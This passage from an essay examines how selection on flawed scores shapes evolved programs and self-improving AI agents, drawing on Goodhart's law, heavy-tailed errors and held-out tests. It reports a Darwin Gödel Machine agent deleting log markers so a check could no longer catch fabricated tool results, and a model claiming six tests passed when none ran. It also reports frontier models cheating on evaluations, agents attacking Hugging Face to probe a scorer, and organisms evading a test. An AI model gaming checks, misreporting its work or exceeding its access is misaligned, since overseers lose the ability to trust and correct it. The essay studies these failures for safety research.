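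Selection also had the welcome side effect of reducing *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without achieving the intended aim. Srikanth and colleagues tested several versions on a different type of task. The first version did this in 55% of 38 test cases and the last in 32%, although reward hacking was not part of the fitness function. This may be a correlated response. The final agent tells its language model that the score will depend on hidden data and that solutions should work generally, which would discourage reward hacking.

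The evidence is weak, though, because the difference is about nine test cases and all the versions belong to one line of descent. Chance is as hard to rule out as it was with Hall's rats. Selection on code also doesn't reliably make agents more honest, since one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cheated in a separate experiment.

### Whether complex software has evolved from scratch

In 2018 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch and without human help. He counted software as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" meant not starting with an existing version of the program, although he allowed existing software libraries.

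In one of Yampolskiy's examples, a project took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" along with some stray characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took about six million generations. He also cites a review which found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops. He thought that many of the field's supposed successes were improvements to existing solutions, and that most of the progress came from using more computing power to search more possibilities. He believed the problem required too much computation for the methods people were using.

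Some of AlphaEvolve's programs would certainly take a programmer more than an hour to write, so they pass the first part of Yampolskiy's test. It is more doubtful that they evolved from scratch. The search for matrix methods began with a working program. AlphaEvolve can also start with much cruder code, such as functions that always return the same number, but it still depends on a language model trained on a vast amount of code written by people. If that model counts as just another software library, AlphaEvolve might satisfy Yampolskiy's wording, but it would hardly serve his purpose, which was to find out whether variation and selection could produce software without relying on programmers' skill.

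Language models have also made his test less informative. A good model can write code that would take a programmer an hour in a single attempt, without selection. To show what selection contributes, an experiment now has to compare the same model's results with and without it, as Novikov and colleagues did.

Yampolskiy's objection therefore still stands for a developer who starts with random programs. It matters much less for one who starts with a trained model, who can get capable software by selection but can no longer claim to be repeating what natural evolution did.

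### How fast it goes, and whether it compounds

These systems are far faster than breeding animals. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours, and AIDE² produced one about every two hours. Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of their training software, which took days of automated work instead of several months of human effort.

An even faster search took place in September 2026, if OpenAI's account is right. Lo and Zhao report the company's claim that about 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel, had found a proposed solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down. OpenAI claimed that they can, at least when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The agents reportedly took 88 hours, or about a century of combined working time, and then another 17 hours to write the proof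 in a form that a computer could check.

Lo and Zhao compare this search to evolution because the agents tried many approaches and built on the promising ones. But the selection was among ideas for a proof. Nothing in their account suggests that OpenAI copied the better agents and deleted the worse ones, so the run is evidence of how quickly many agents can search, but not of how quickly selection can improve an agent.

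Adding more agents may also help less than expected. In Lo and Zhao's model, even on the easiest problems, the benefit of testing *n* variants grows only in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, so going from 100 variants to 10,000 would only double the benefit. On harder problems, the benefit approaches a fixed ceiling.

For the argument about very intelligent AI, it matters more whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In a small example, AlphaEvolve made one of the basic operations used to train Gemini 23% faster, and so helped to improve the kind of model it depends on. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the operation took up about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast version would therefore have saved no more than about 5%.

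A program that improves its own foundations can still improve them slowly. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each cycle of improvement takes months. If a cycle took six months and always saved 1%, halving the training time would take about 34 years. A developer could improve many parts of the process at once, though, and later gains might be larger.

A simple calculation shows what rapid compounding would require. Suppose each improvement makes the system *g* times as fast at research, while the next improvement takes *d* times as much work to find. Then

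time for next improvement = time for last improvement × d/g

If *g* is 1.10 and *d* is 1.05, each round is about 4.5% shorter than the one before, so progress accelerates. In theory, infinitely many rounds would take only 22 times as long as the first, although some physical limit would stop the acceleration long before that. If *d* is 1.20 instead, the system still keeps getting better at research, but each round takes about 9% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes more than twice as long as the first.

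In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the second case is more likely. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For example, chip-makers have kept doubling the number of components on a chip, but economists estimate that each doubling now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks. If half of each round is spent on tests that can't be sped up, even an infinitely fast researcher could only halve the length of the round.

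The usual reply is that AI can supply the extra researchers. Srikanth and colleagues present self-improving research agents as a possible way to overcome diminishing returns, because a better agent does more research for the same money. This does not refute Thorstad, who can accept that research agents will improve. The two sides disagree about whether *g* will stay larger than *d* for long enough to matter, which researchers can try to measure.

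The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that *g* is greater than 1. The best score on SWE-bench reached 50.0% when improved agents wrote the edits, but only 39.0% when the original agent wrote them all, so better agents apparently made better improvements. However, this assumes that an agent good at coding tasks is also good at improving agents, which may not always be true. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to avoid this assumption by judging an agent partly by its descendants, much as cattle breeders judge a bull by how much milk his daughters give.

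The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own rules for choosing parents or keeping an archive, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can rewrite even the procedure they use to make improvements. A better procedure could raise *g*, but a bad change could damage every later generation.

The most direct test of compounding comes from AIDE². Srikanth and colleagues took the best research agent from the first 50 versions and had it write the rewrites. They compared it with the engineers' agent in the same role, running each three times for 50 rounds from the same starting point. If the evolved agent had clearly done better, it would have suggested that selection was producing agents that were better at improving agents as well as at research.

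The evolved agent and the engineers' agent had almost identical average final scores, 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final score after about 20 rounds, while the engineers' agent took about 40, which may be a sign of faster progress. But results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

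## Experiments in which selection met the score and missed the aim

Fast selection can raise the score for many generations without bringing the candidates closer to the intended aim. Researchers who use artificial evolution have seen this for decades, but they mostly passed the stories on by word of mouth. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 first-hand stories. Some describe happy surprises or parallels with biology, and others describe high scores that came with a result nobody wanted.

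### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with their bodies and controllers evolving together. He hoped to see them walk or crawl. The fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Selection produced tall, stiff towers that fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. Anyone who watched the creatures move could see the fault. Sims corrected it by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

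Towers probably did so well because every small increase in height raised the score, just as every correct digit did in the 20-digit problem. When a 10-metre tower topples, its midpoint moves about 5 metres sideways, an average of 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores about twice as much. Walking is harder to evolve because limbs are of little use until a controller can coordinate them.

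Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jumped. His first fitness function was the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah therefore changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some very tall creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before. When he watched them, he found that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air.

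### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. Its fitness function is the number of tests a program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. This program would have failed a test that checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input.

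Another experiment used selection to repair broken programs. The researchers scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which they kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks to every program when the files were missing. Selection could then no longer favour better programs, because all the candidates had the same score. The researchers eventually got real repairs by changing the tests or forbidding certain behaviour.

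Selection can also exploit errors in a simulation. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He wanted a quick, smooth stop, and the score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, so he became suspicious when almost perfect solutions appeared at once, even for heavy bombers. The winning programs applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number, which rolled over to zero like the mileage counter in an old car. The simulator therefore calculated no stress, although the same software would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

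A developer can't guard against every such error in advance, because some are unknown to everyone. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and the strategy found a sequence of moves that made the game award points almost without limit. The best score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Even people who had developed a version of the game decades earlier did not know about the bug.

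### Right answers without the intended ability

A fault is harder to notice when the candidates' behaviour looks correct. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were meant to learn, during their lives, which objects were safe to eat. They changed which objects were safe in each generation so that a network could not inherit the answers. The score rewarded eating food and avoiding poison.

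The networks chose correctly between food and poison every time, but they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their input. The researchers found that food and poison had always alternated, so a network could choose correctly by reversing whatever had just earned a reward, without learning anything about the objects. Checking only the networks' choices would not have revealed this. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

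Whether an unexpected solution counts as a failure depends on the intended aim. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they evolved a large collection of gaits that differed in how much of the time they used each foot. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk with all six feet off the ground, but selection produced a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team welcomed this gait because they wanted variety, but it would have counted as a failure if they had wanted to test the robot's feet.

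Selection can also produce unwanted traits even when the score is accurate. Evolved programs often fill up with code that does nothing, although no fitness function rewards length. This junk code spreads because it protects a program's offspring by making random changes less likely to hit the working parts. This is another form of the "survival of the flattest". The junk slows down testing, and it also slows progress because fewer mutations change what the program does.

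### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Of these cases, Charles Ofria's experiment most closely matches the worry about hidden goals, because his digital organisms behaved differently during a test than outside it. He was using Avida, a platform in which programs copy themselves, to study how such organisms cope with high mutation rates. In Avida, organisms that perform certain tasks run faster and therefore copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to separate this advantage from an organism's ability to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent any improvement in copying speed.

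Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant alone in a test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Copying speeds stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore seemed not to reproduce during the test, but in the normal environment they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

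Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but speeds continued to rise because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the task afterwards. Testing each mutant ten times independently would have let only about one in a thousand of these organisms through, but would have required ten times as much testing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This removed the gap between how an organism behaved in a separate test and how it behaved in the population.

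Lehman and colleagues describe the organisms as "playing dead", but the process required no understanding or intent. Suppose a thousand mutants copy faster than their parents, and one of them also happens to contain code that stops it copying when it receives certain numbers. The test deletes the other 999 and returns that one to the population. If the population has 10,000 members and the mutant's line grows 10% faster per generation than the rest, its descendants will make up half the population after about 97 generations. The organism needs no information about the test, because the test selects for stopping by deleting every fast copier that doesn't stop.

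The same process then protects later improvements in copying speed, because a descendant that inherits the stopping code shows a speed of zero in the test, however fast it copies elsewhere. From that point, the test no longer limits the trait that Ofria built it to control.

The organisms had not learned a goal of evading the test either. When Ofria changed the inputs, the old trick stopped working, and selection preserved different mutations that happened to work under the new conditions, much as bacteria become resistant to a drug. No individual organism searched for another way to pass. Whether rewarding a more capable system for cheating could give it a lasting goal is a separate question.

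### The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model writes each change, whereas Ofria's organisms changed through random mutation. In an experiment separate from the main coding runs, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the model behind its agents. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output when it had not used a tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

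The aim was an agent that really used its tools. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool ran, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could earn up to one point on a task for avoiding such imitations and, if it avoided them completely, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks.

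The run lasted 150 rounds. One agent honestly reached 1.67 out of 2, the average an agent would get by scoring two points on two tasks and one on the third. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried various remedies, such as removing invented tool results from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two rounds of changes to the original code. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could no longer detect false reports. The underlying fault remained.

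The system's archive preserves each agent's ancestry and code changes, so Zhang and colleagues could trace the perfect score to the edit responsible. They had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, but this was not enough to prevent cheating. They found that cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the code, but give no counts for either condition.

The edit may not have been a deliberate attempt to cheat. A comment in the new code describes it as a change to a "structured format", and programmers often reorganise logs for innocent reasons. The code alone doesn't show why the model made the change. Whatever the reason, the higher score improved the agent's chance of being selected as a parent.

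### Similar behaviour in frontier models

The most capable current models also cheat on tests, but their developers trained them mainly by gradient methods, so their behaviour is not direct evidence about selection. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, judging length by how long a task takes people (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure robust. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, although it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity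 test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An early account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said they did so to steal the test's solutions. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded in August that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" finding out how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had started trying to cheat after receiving unintentionally impossible tasks. The investigators caution that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to analyse the records.

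### How common such failures are

The anecdotes can't show how often selection goes wrong. Lehman and colleagues chose them as "greatest hits", and nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd happened. If the 90 submissions came from 1,000 projects, about 9% of projects produced a story worth sending in, but if they came from 100,000, less than 0.1% did. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but did not run such a survey.

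Lehman wrote in 2019 that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary algorithms has encountered reward hacking. Researchers usually adjust the fitness function until the problem goes away and then publish only the final experiment, so the literature probably understates how often it happens. This is one researcher's judgement rather than a measurement, but it makes the published cases harder to dismiss as rare accidents.

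Researchers repaired most of the faults, but not all. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and selection put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

The number of repairs is also less reassuring than it looks because of an observation selection effect. The collection of anecdotes could include only those failures that someone noticed, so it shows that people can catch such failures but not what share they catch.

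Researchers often became suspicious because a score was too good or a solution looked absurd. Someone has to know roughly what a good solution would be like to recognise either sign. In a project that Marc Schoenauer describes, researchers evolved maps of underground rock to match the echoes from controlled explosions. They were delighted with the scores until an expert saw the maps, which showed chaotic piles of rock that no specialist would accept. If an AI system worked on problems beyond any expert's knowledge, its developer might have nobody who could judge its solutions in this way.

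Most of these failures also happened in simulations, where they wasted little more than time. A researcher could let a creature fall over, correct the score and try again. Trial and error is much less suitable for a system that acts in the real world, where the first failure may do harm.

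## The mathematics of selecting on a flawed score

The stories of falling towers and faulty simulators show that selecting on a flawed score can go wrong, but not how much a developer should expect to lose. In simple cases, we can calculate the expected loss.

Suppose that a candidate's score is its true value plus an error. Each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two are independent, so the test is no more likely to overrate a bad candidate than a good one. If a developer tests 100 candidates, the best score will be about 3.5 on average. Because true value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of a high score. The winner's true value is therefore about 1.8 on average, and the rest of its score is error. With a million candidates, the best score is about 6.9 on average, and again about half of it is true value.

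Selecting harder still raises the winner's true value here, from 1.8 to 3.4, although its score also exaggerates that value by more. A perfect test would have found candidates with true values of 2.5 and 4.9, so the developer loses about 29% of the possible gain to the test's errors in both cases.

For bell curves centred on zero, the general rule is

expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

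The fraction works like heritability, which determined how much of the chosen tomato plants' advantage reached their offspring. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, the fraction would be a tenth. The highest-scoring of a million candidates would then have a score of about 15 but a true value of only about 1.5.

This is the mildest form of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest player is probably not the best. A developer who knows both variances can use them to discount every score and correct their expectations, but the same candidate still ranks first.

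### When very large errors are likely

Very large errors are extremely rare on a bell curve. They are still uncommon, but far more likely, in distributions with *heavy tails*. Software bugs like the one in Feldt's braking simulator could easily produce heavy-tailed errors.

Suppose a test gives every candidate at least one undeserved point, and the chance of getting more than *x* undeserved points is 1/x³. One candidate in a thousand then gets more than 10 undeserved points, and one in a million gets more than 100. True value follows the same bell curve as before. The table shows the winner's average true value under each kind of error.

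| Candidates tested | Bell-curve errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

With a million candidates and heavy-tailed errors, the winner typically scores over 100. The best candidate in the population has a true value of only about 5, so nearly all of the winner's score is error, and the winner is hardly better than a candidate picked at random. With only ten candidates, the two tests work equally well, so a developer would not notice the problem in a small trial.

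A proof in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* covers cases like this one, where the errors have heavy tails and true value has much lighter ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by studying the correlation between the score and the goal. As selection becomes stricter, this correlation weakens very slowly if the errors follow a bell curve, but it can become negative if they are like those in the last example.

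If the score's errors are independent of true value, choosing the highest scorer cannot be worse on average than choosing at random. If they are connected, it can be much worse. Suppose the few candidates able to manipulate the test also do serious harm in use. They will rarely be chosen under weak selection but nearly always under strong selection. *Embedded Agency* treats such sharp changes as a separate form of Goodhart's law, which is harder to anticipate because the score may have worked well over the whole range that anyone had tried.

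*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the errors to depend on true value. When the errors and true value both had light tails, this dependence did not change the nature of the effect. When only the errors had heavy tails, the paper gives an example in which pushing the score too far was counterproductive.

So a developer needs to know what kind of errors a test makes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined reward models, which learn to predict people's judgements and then score a language model's answers during training. The errors looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about those reward models, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

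### Programs that design their successors

So far the developer has picked one winner from a fixed set of candidates. In evolution, the winners also produce the next candidates. Harris uses a tree of possible programs to model this for AI systems that design their own successors. The first program is the root. Branches lead from each program to the successors it might design, and each branch has a probability. Evolution moves only outwards along the branches, so it never returns to an earlier design.

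People control the fitness function, which in this model is the amount of computing power they give to each program's descendants, but they do not control which successors a program designs.

Fitness does not have to rise under these conditions. Harris gives a counterexample in which every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last, so fitness falls towards zero. People cannot give more resources to a better program if no program has designed one. In the Price equation, the selection term is then zero, because there is no variation to select from, and the term for changes between parents and offspring is always negative.

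A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to its long-term success. Suppose that program A leaves three copies and each of its descendants leaves one, while program B leaves one copy and each of its descendants leaves two. After three generations, A has three living descendants and B has four. After ten, A still has three and B has 512.

Harris measures this kind of success with the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation in the long run. The average is geometric because growth multiplies, so a line whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 grows as fast as one whose fitness is always 2. A program's lineage exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, since the ancestor's line includes the program's descendants. A developer who kept only the programs with the highest current fitness would discard B. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel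 Machine would have lost its eventual winner if it had discarded every agent that scored worse than its parent.

Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest level that any program in the tree can reach if two conditions hold. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, called *η-locking*, is that every program has at least a fixed probability η (eta) of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can produce only more locked copies.

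Suppose a program with a fitness of 5 appears, and a tenth of its offspring are locked copies. However badly the other offspring turn out, the locked copies multiply fivefold in every generation and eventually outnumber any line that grows more slowly. As long as fitness has an upper limit, the population therefore cannot permanently lose a good design. Without a limit, a new program may be so fit that its offspring swamp all the earlier locked copies, and most of those offspring may be useless. This can happen again with the next record-breaking program.

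### Deception and rare disasters

Higher fitness helps people only if fitness reflects what they want. Harris considers a case where human evaluators decide how much computing power each program gets, and a program can get more by being capable or by deceiving the evaluators. The two contributions add together, and programs pass on capability and deception independently. If the two earlier conditions also hold, both contributions rise to their maximum.

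Suppose that capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3. An honest program with the highest possible capability has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable deceptive program has 13 and so multiplies 1.3 times as fast. Even if the deceptive type starts as one program in a million, it will outnumber the honest type after about 53 generations, and like Ofria's organisms, it needs no understanding or intent to do so.

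The conclusion depends on deception not lowering a program's fitness. Deception could lower fitness if it used computing power that the program needed for real work, or if evaluators cut off the programs they caught, and selection would then remove it. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems and any way they adjust to how people behave, so the model doesn't cover a program that learns which evaluators are easiest to fool.

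Even without deception, very high average fitness may not prevent a disaster. Suppose the share of failing programs halves in each generation, but the harm from each failure triples. The total expected harm then grows by half per generation, even though almost every program works better than its ancestors. This is possible because the harm has no upper limit or, in Harris's terms, utility has no lower bound. He gives an extreme example in which one program with zero fitness is enough to make total utility minus infinity.

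Harris proves that if expected utility is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, average expected utility approaches that of programs with the highest reachable fitness. This is desirable only if the fittest programs are also useful. If the fitness function rewards something else, the theorem implies that the population will converge on programs that do that instead.

### Faster search for the wrong target

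Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which the developer's mistake is a single wrong number. In each generation, every individual chooses one of two actions, chance determines which action succeeds, and only the individuals that chose it reproduce. A population grows fastest when the share choosing each action matches that action's probability of success. If everyone made the same choice, the population would die out the first time that choice failed. In the main example, the best share for the first action has just changed from 40% to 60%.

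Their Theorem 5 covers agents whose evaluator has the wrong target, such as 50%. The evaluator keeps whichever variant of the agents is closest to 50%, and learning then moves their behaviour further in the same direction. By the evaluator's measure, they improve exactly as fast as they would with a correct target, and testing more variants makes them improve faster. But in reality, they at first lose about 8% of their growth per generation to outdated behaviour. This loss falls to 2% as they approach 50%, and remains at that level. If the evaluator's target were 30%, the loss would rise to about 17%.

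The rest of the population can still correct the mistake. One in 10,000 individuals already behaves in the best way and ignores the evaluator. Reproduction depends on actual success, so their descendants gradually outnumber the others. The next table shows the results of Lo and Zhao's formulas for three wrong targets when the correct target is 60%.

| Evaluator's target | Growth lost per generation at that target | Time until the correct type is half the population |
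|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | about 50 generations |
| 50% | 2% | about 450 generations |
| 55% | 0.5% | about 1,800 generations |

Small mistakes last longest because they reduce growth the least. This hardly matters in the model, where only growth counts. Outside the model, a fault that barely slows a company's growth could do great harm to other people, and selection for growth would be just as slow to remove it.

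The model has no mutation, so this correction cannot happen if every individual follows the flawed evaluator. This is a reason for developers not to shape every system with the same test.

### Simulating better tests

Better tests might prevent some of these problems. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores this with a population of simulated models, each of which is a collection of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, which is its effect on the world, and a signal, which is its effect on the model's test score. A belief is deceptive if it does harm but raises the score. In each generation, a lottery that favours high scorers determines which models are copied.

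In the simplest simulations, values and signals follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ (rho), and the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

Before selection, the share of beliefs that are harmful but have positive test signals is 25% if the test cannot detect harm at all, and still about 10% if the correlation between signal and true value is 0.8. With no correlation, selection raised this share from 25% to about 35%, because it favoured beliefs with positive signals and half of those were harmful.

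Eicher's most alarming result comes from simulations with three clusters of beliefs: benign, neutral and deceptive. The deceptive cluster made up 10% of beliefs at the start, and the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32%, but these figures count different things. The 32% includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs from all three clusters, and the neutral cluster contains many of them. An earlier write-up, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, lists how widely the beliefs in each cluster vary. If the final simulations used the same settings, about 27% to 30% of beliefs already met this broader definition at the start. Selection would then have added only a few percentage points, less than the usual variation between runs.

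Eicher then tried several remedies, measuring the deceptive share on a scale from 0 to 1. Evaluators that gradually became better at recognising harm lowered this share by 0.044, but test scores also fell. Adaptive tests, with new questions aimed at common harmful beliefs, reduced the models' average true value when used alone. Combining both remedies with mutation, which brought in new beliefs from outside the population, worked best. It lowered the deceptive share by 0.087 and raised true value, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

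The simulations are very stylised. Beliefs act independently, every evaluator uses the same standard, and no model plans or reacts to being tested. The simulations also assume much of what a developer would need to achieve, because they improve evaluators simply by increasing the correlation between signals and true values. The results suggest that better tests may work best when the population also has better alternatives to select, but the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about real AI systems.

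### Objective scores and held-out tests

Harris provisionally recommends capping fitness and basing it on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgement. If no person decides which programs reproduce, a program gains nothing by deceiving people.

But programs have gamed objective tests too, as Feldt's brake software and the Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score showed. Harris accepts that reward hacking would continue under automatic scoring, and claims only that systems would no longer gain by deceiving human evaluators. Even this may be too optimistic, because automatic tests can also select for systems that hide what they do. Ofria's organisms hid their copying speed from a test that involved no human judgement.

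An upper limit on fitness prevents one faulty score from giving a program unlimited resources, but it does not help a developer tell which programs at the limit deserved to reach it.

Another remedy is a *held-out test*, which plays no part in selection. In the example with bell-curve errors, the best of a million candidates scored 6.9. On a second test with new, independent errors, the same candidate would score about 3.4 on average, which is its true value. The difference between the two scores would show roughly how much the first score was inflated.

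In August 2026, Anthropic described a version of this for an automated researcher meant to correct faults in AI models. For each fault, the researcher tried to improve a score based on three to five benchmarks, and it never saw another, held-out benchmark. The visible benchmarks also differed from each other. For example, those for harmful requests disguised the requests in three different ways, so a trick that worked against only one disguise would earn a limited score.

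Held-out tests require extra computation, and repeated use makes them less reliable. If a developer runs selection 100 times and keeps the result that does best on the held-out test, that test has become part of the fitness function, and its score also exaggerates the winner's true value. A developer could instead select on the average of both tests. In the bell-curve example, this raises the winner's true value from 3.4 to 4.0, but it doubles the amount of testing and leaves no independent check. Neither approach helps with mistakes that both tests share, so if two simulators contain the same bug, a candidate that exploits it will pass both.

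### Limits on how strongly to select

A developer can also select less strongly, for example by choosing at random from the top tenth of candidates instead of taking the highest scorer. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, the random choice has an average true value of about 1.3 however many candidates there are, while the top scorer in a million averages 0.04. With bell-curve errors, the random choice averages about 1.2, compared with 3.4 for the top scorer, so selecting less strongly gives up almost two-thirds of the gain. The developer may have to decide without knowing which case applies, because the largest errors are too rare to appear in a small sample.

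*Embedded Agency* discusses this approach, which limits the expected harm even if we don't know where the score's errors are. When we choose at random from the top tenth, any given candidate is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random choice from all the candidates. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of a purely random choice, even if all the dangerous candidates are in the top tenth. But this limit helps little if a random candidate is already dangerous.

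Training by gradient descent often uses a different limit, a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to each possible answer. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty works well when the reward's errors are light-tailed, but that when they are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an extremely high reward while being no more useful than the original.

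For example, suppose the original model gives a worthless answer once in a million times, and a bug awards that answer a million points. A new version that gives it once in a thousand times will gain about 1,000 points on average. Yet its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.006, because 999 answers in 1,000 are unchanged. An ordinary penalty on that divergence would therefore be very small.

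Limits on selection also weaken as evolution continues, because the effects of each generation multiply. A developer who chooses from the top tenth in every generation can make a particular line of descent up to ten times as likely after one generation, a hundred times after two and ten billion times after ten. To keep this multiplier small over thousands of generations, the developer would have to select so weakly in each one that evolution would be much slower.

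## How selection for performance shapes a system's goals

Selection of any strength acts on what candidates do, not on why they do it. A short calculation shows how a test changes the number of systems that aim at true answers and the number that aim at high marks.

Suppose each candidate answers 500 questions drawn at random from a large bank, and the developer discards any candidate that loses a mark. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of the bank, a system that always gives the true answer has a 0.7% chance of surviving (0.99^500). One that always predicts the answer key survives every time. If the two kinds start out equally common, the mark-seekers outnumber the truth-seekers by about 150 to 1 after one round. In general, for any two kinds A and B,

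odds of A against B after the test = odds before × (chance that A passes / chance that B passes)

Correcting the answer key makes the fraction equal to 1, so the odds stay the same and the test favours neither goal. To favour the right goal, the test needs situations in which the two goals lead to different actions, and the developer has to know which action is right.

The odds before the test also matter, and they are hard to estimate because training does not choose evenly among the possible patterns of behaviour. If a test covers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no situations, about a million patterns (2^20) pass it, and only one is exactly what the developer wanted. But neural networks tend to settle on simple rules, and a simple rule that fits the 80 cases may well give the right answers in the other 20. It may also be the wrong rule, as when the foraging networks of Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune passed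 by reversing whatever had just earned a reward.

### What contraception shows

Natural selection favored those of our ancestors who left more copies of their genes, directly or through relatives, yet their descendants use contraception. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why evolution did not simply build in the concept of genetic fitness. An organism that wanted to spread its genes, and knew that it had to eat to do so, would eat without needing a separate appetite, and it would not invent condoms or cookies.

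Natural selection produced appetites rather than a desire for genetic fitness. A small genetic change can slightly strengthen a taste for sugar, which helps immediately. A desire for genetic fitness would require the concept, which nobody had until a few generations ago. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) calls such internal stand-ins for natural selection "vicarious selectors". For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, which stops the harmful behavior before natural selection eliminates it by killing the animal.

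Sims's towers fell over instead of walking because his fitness function was a poor proxy for walking. In human evolution, natural selection acted on reproduction itself rather than a proxy, and people's goals still diverged from it. Even people who study evolutionary biology do not usually start trying to have as many descendants as possible.

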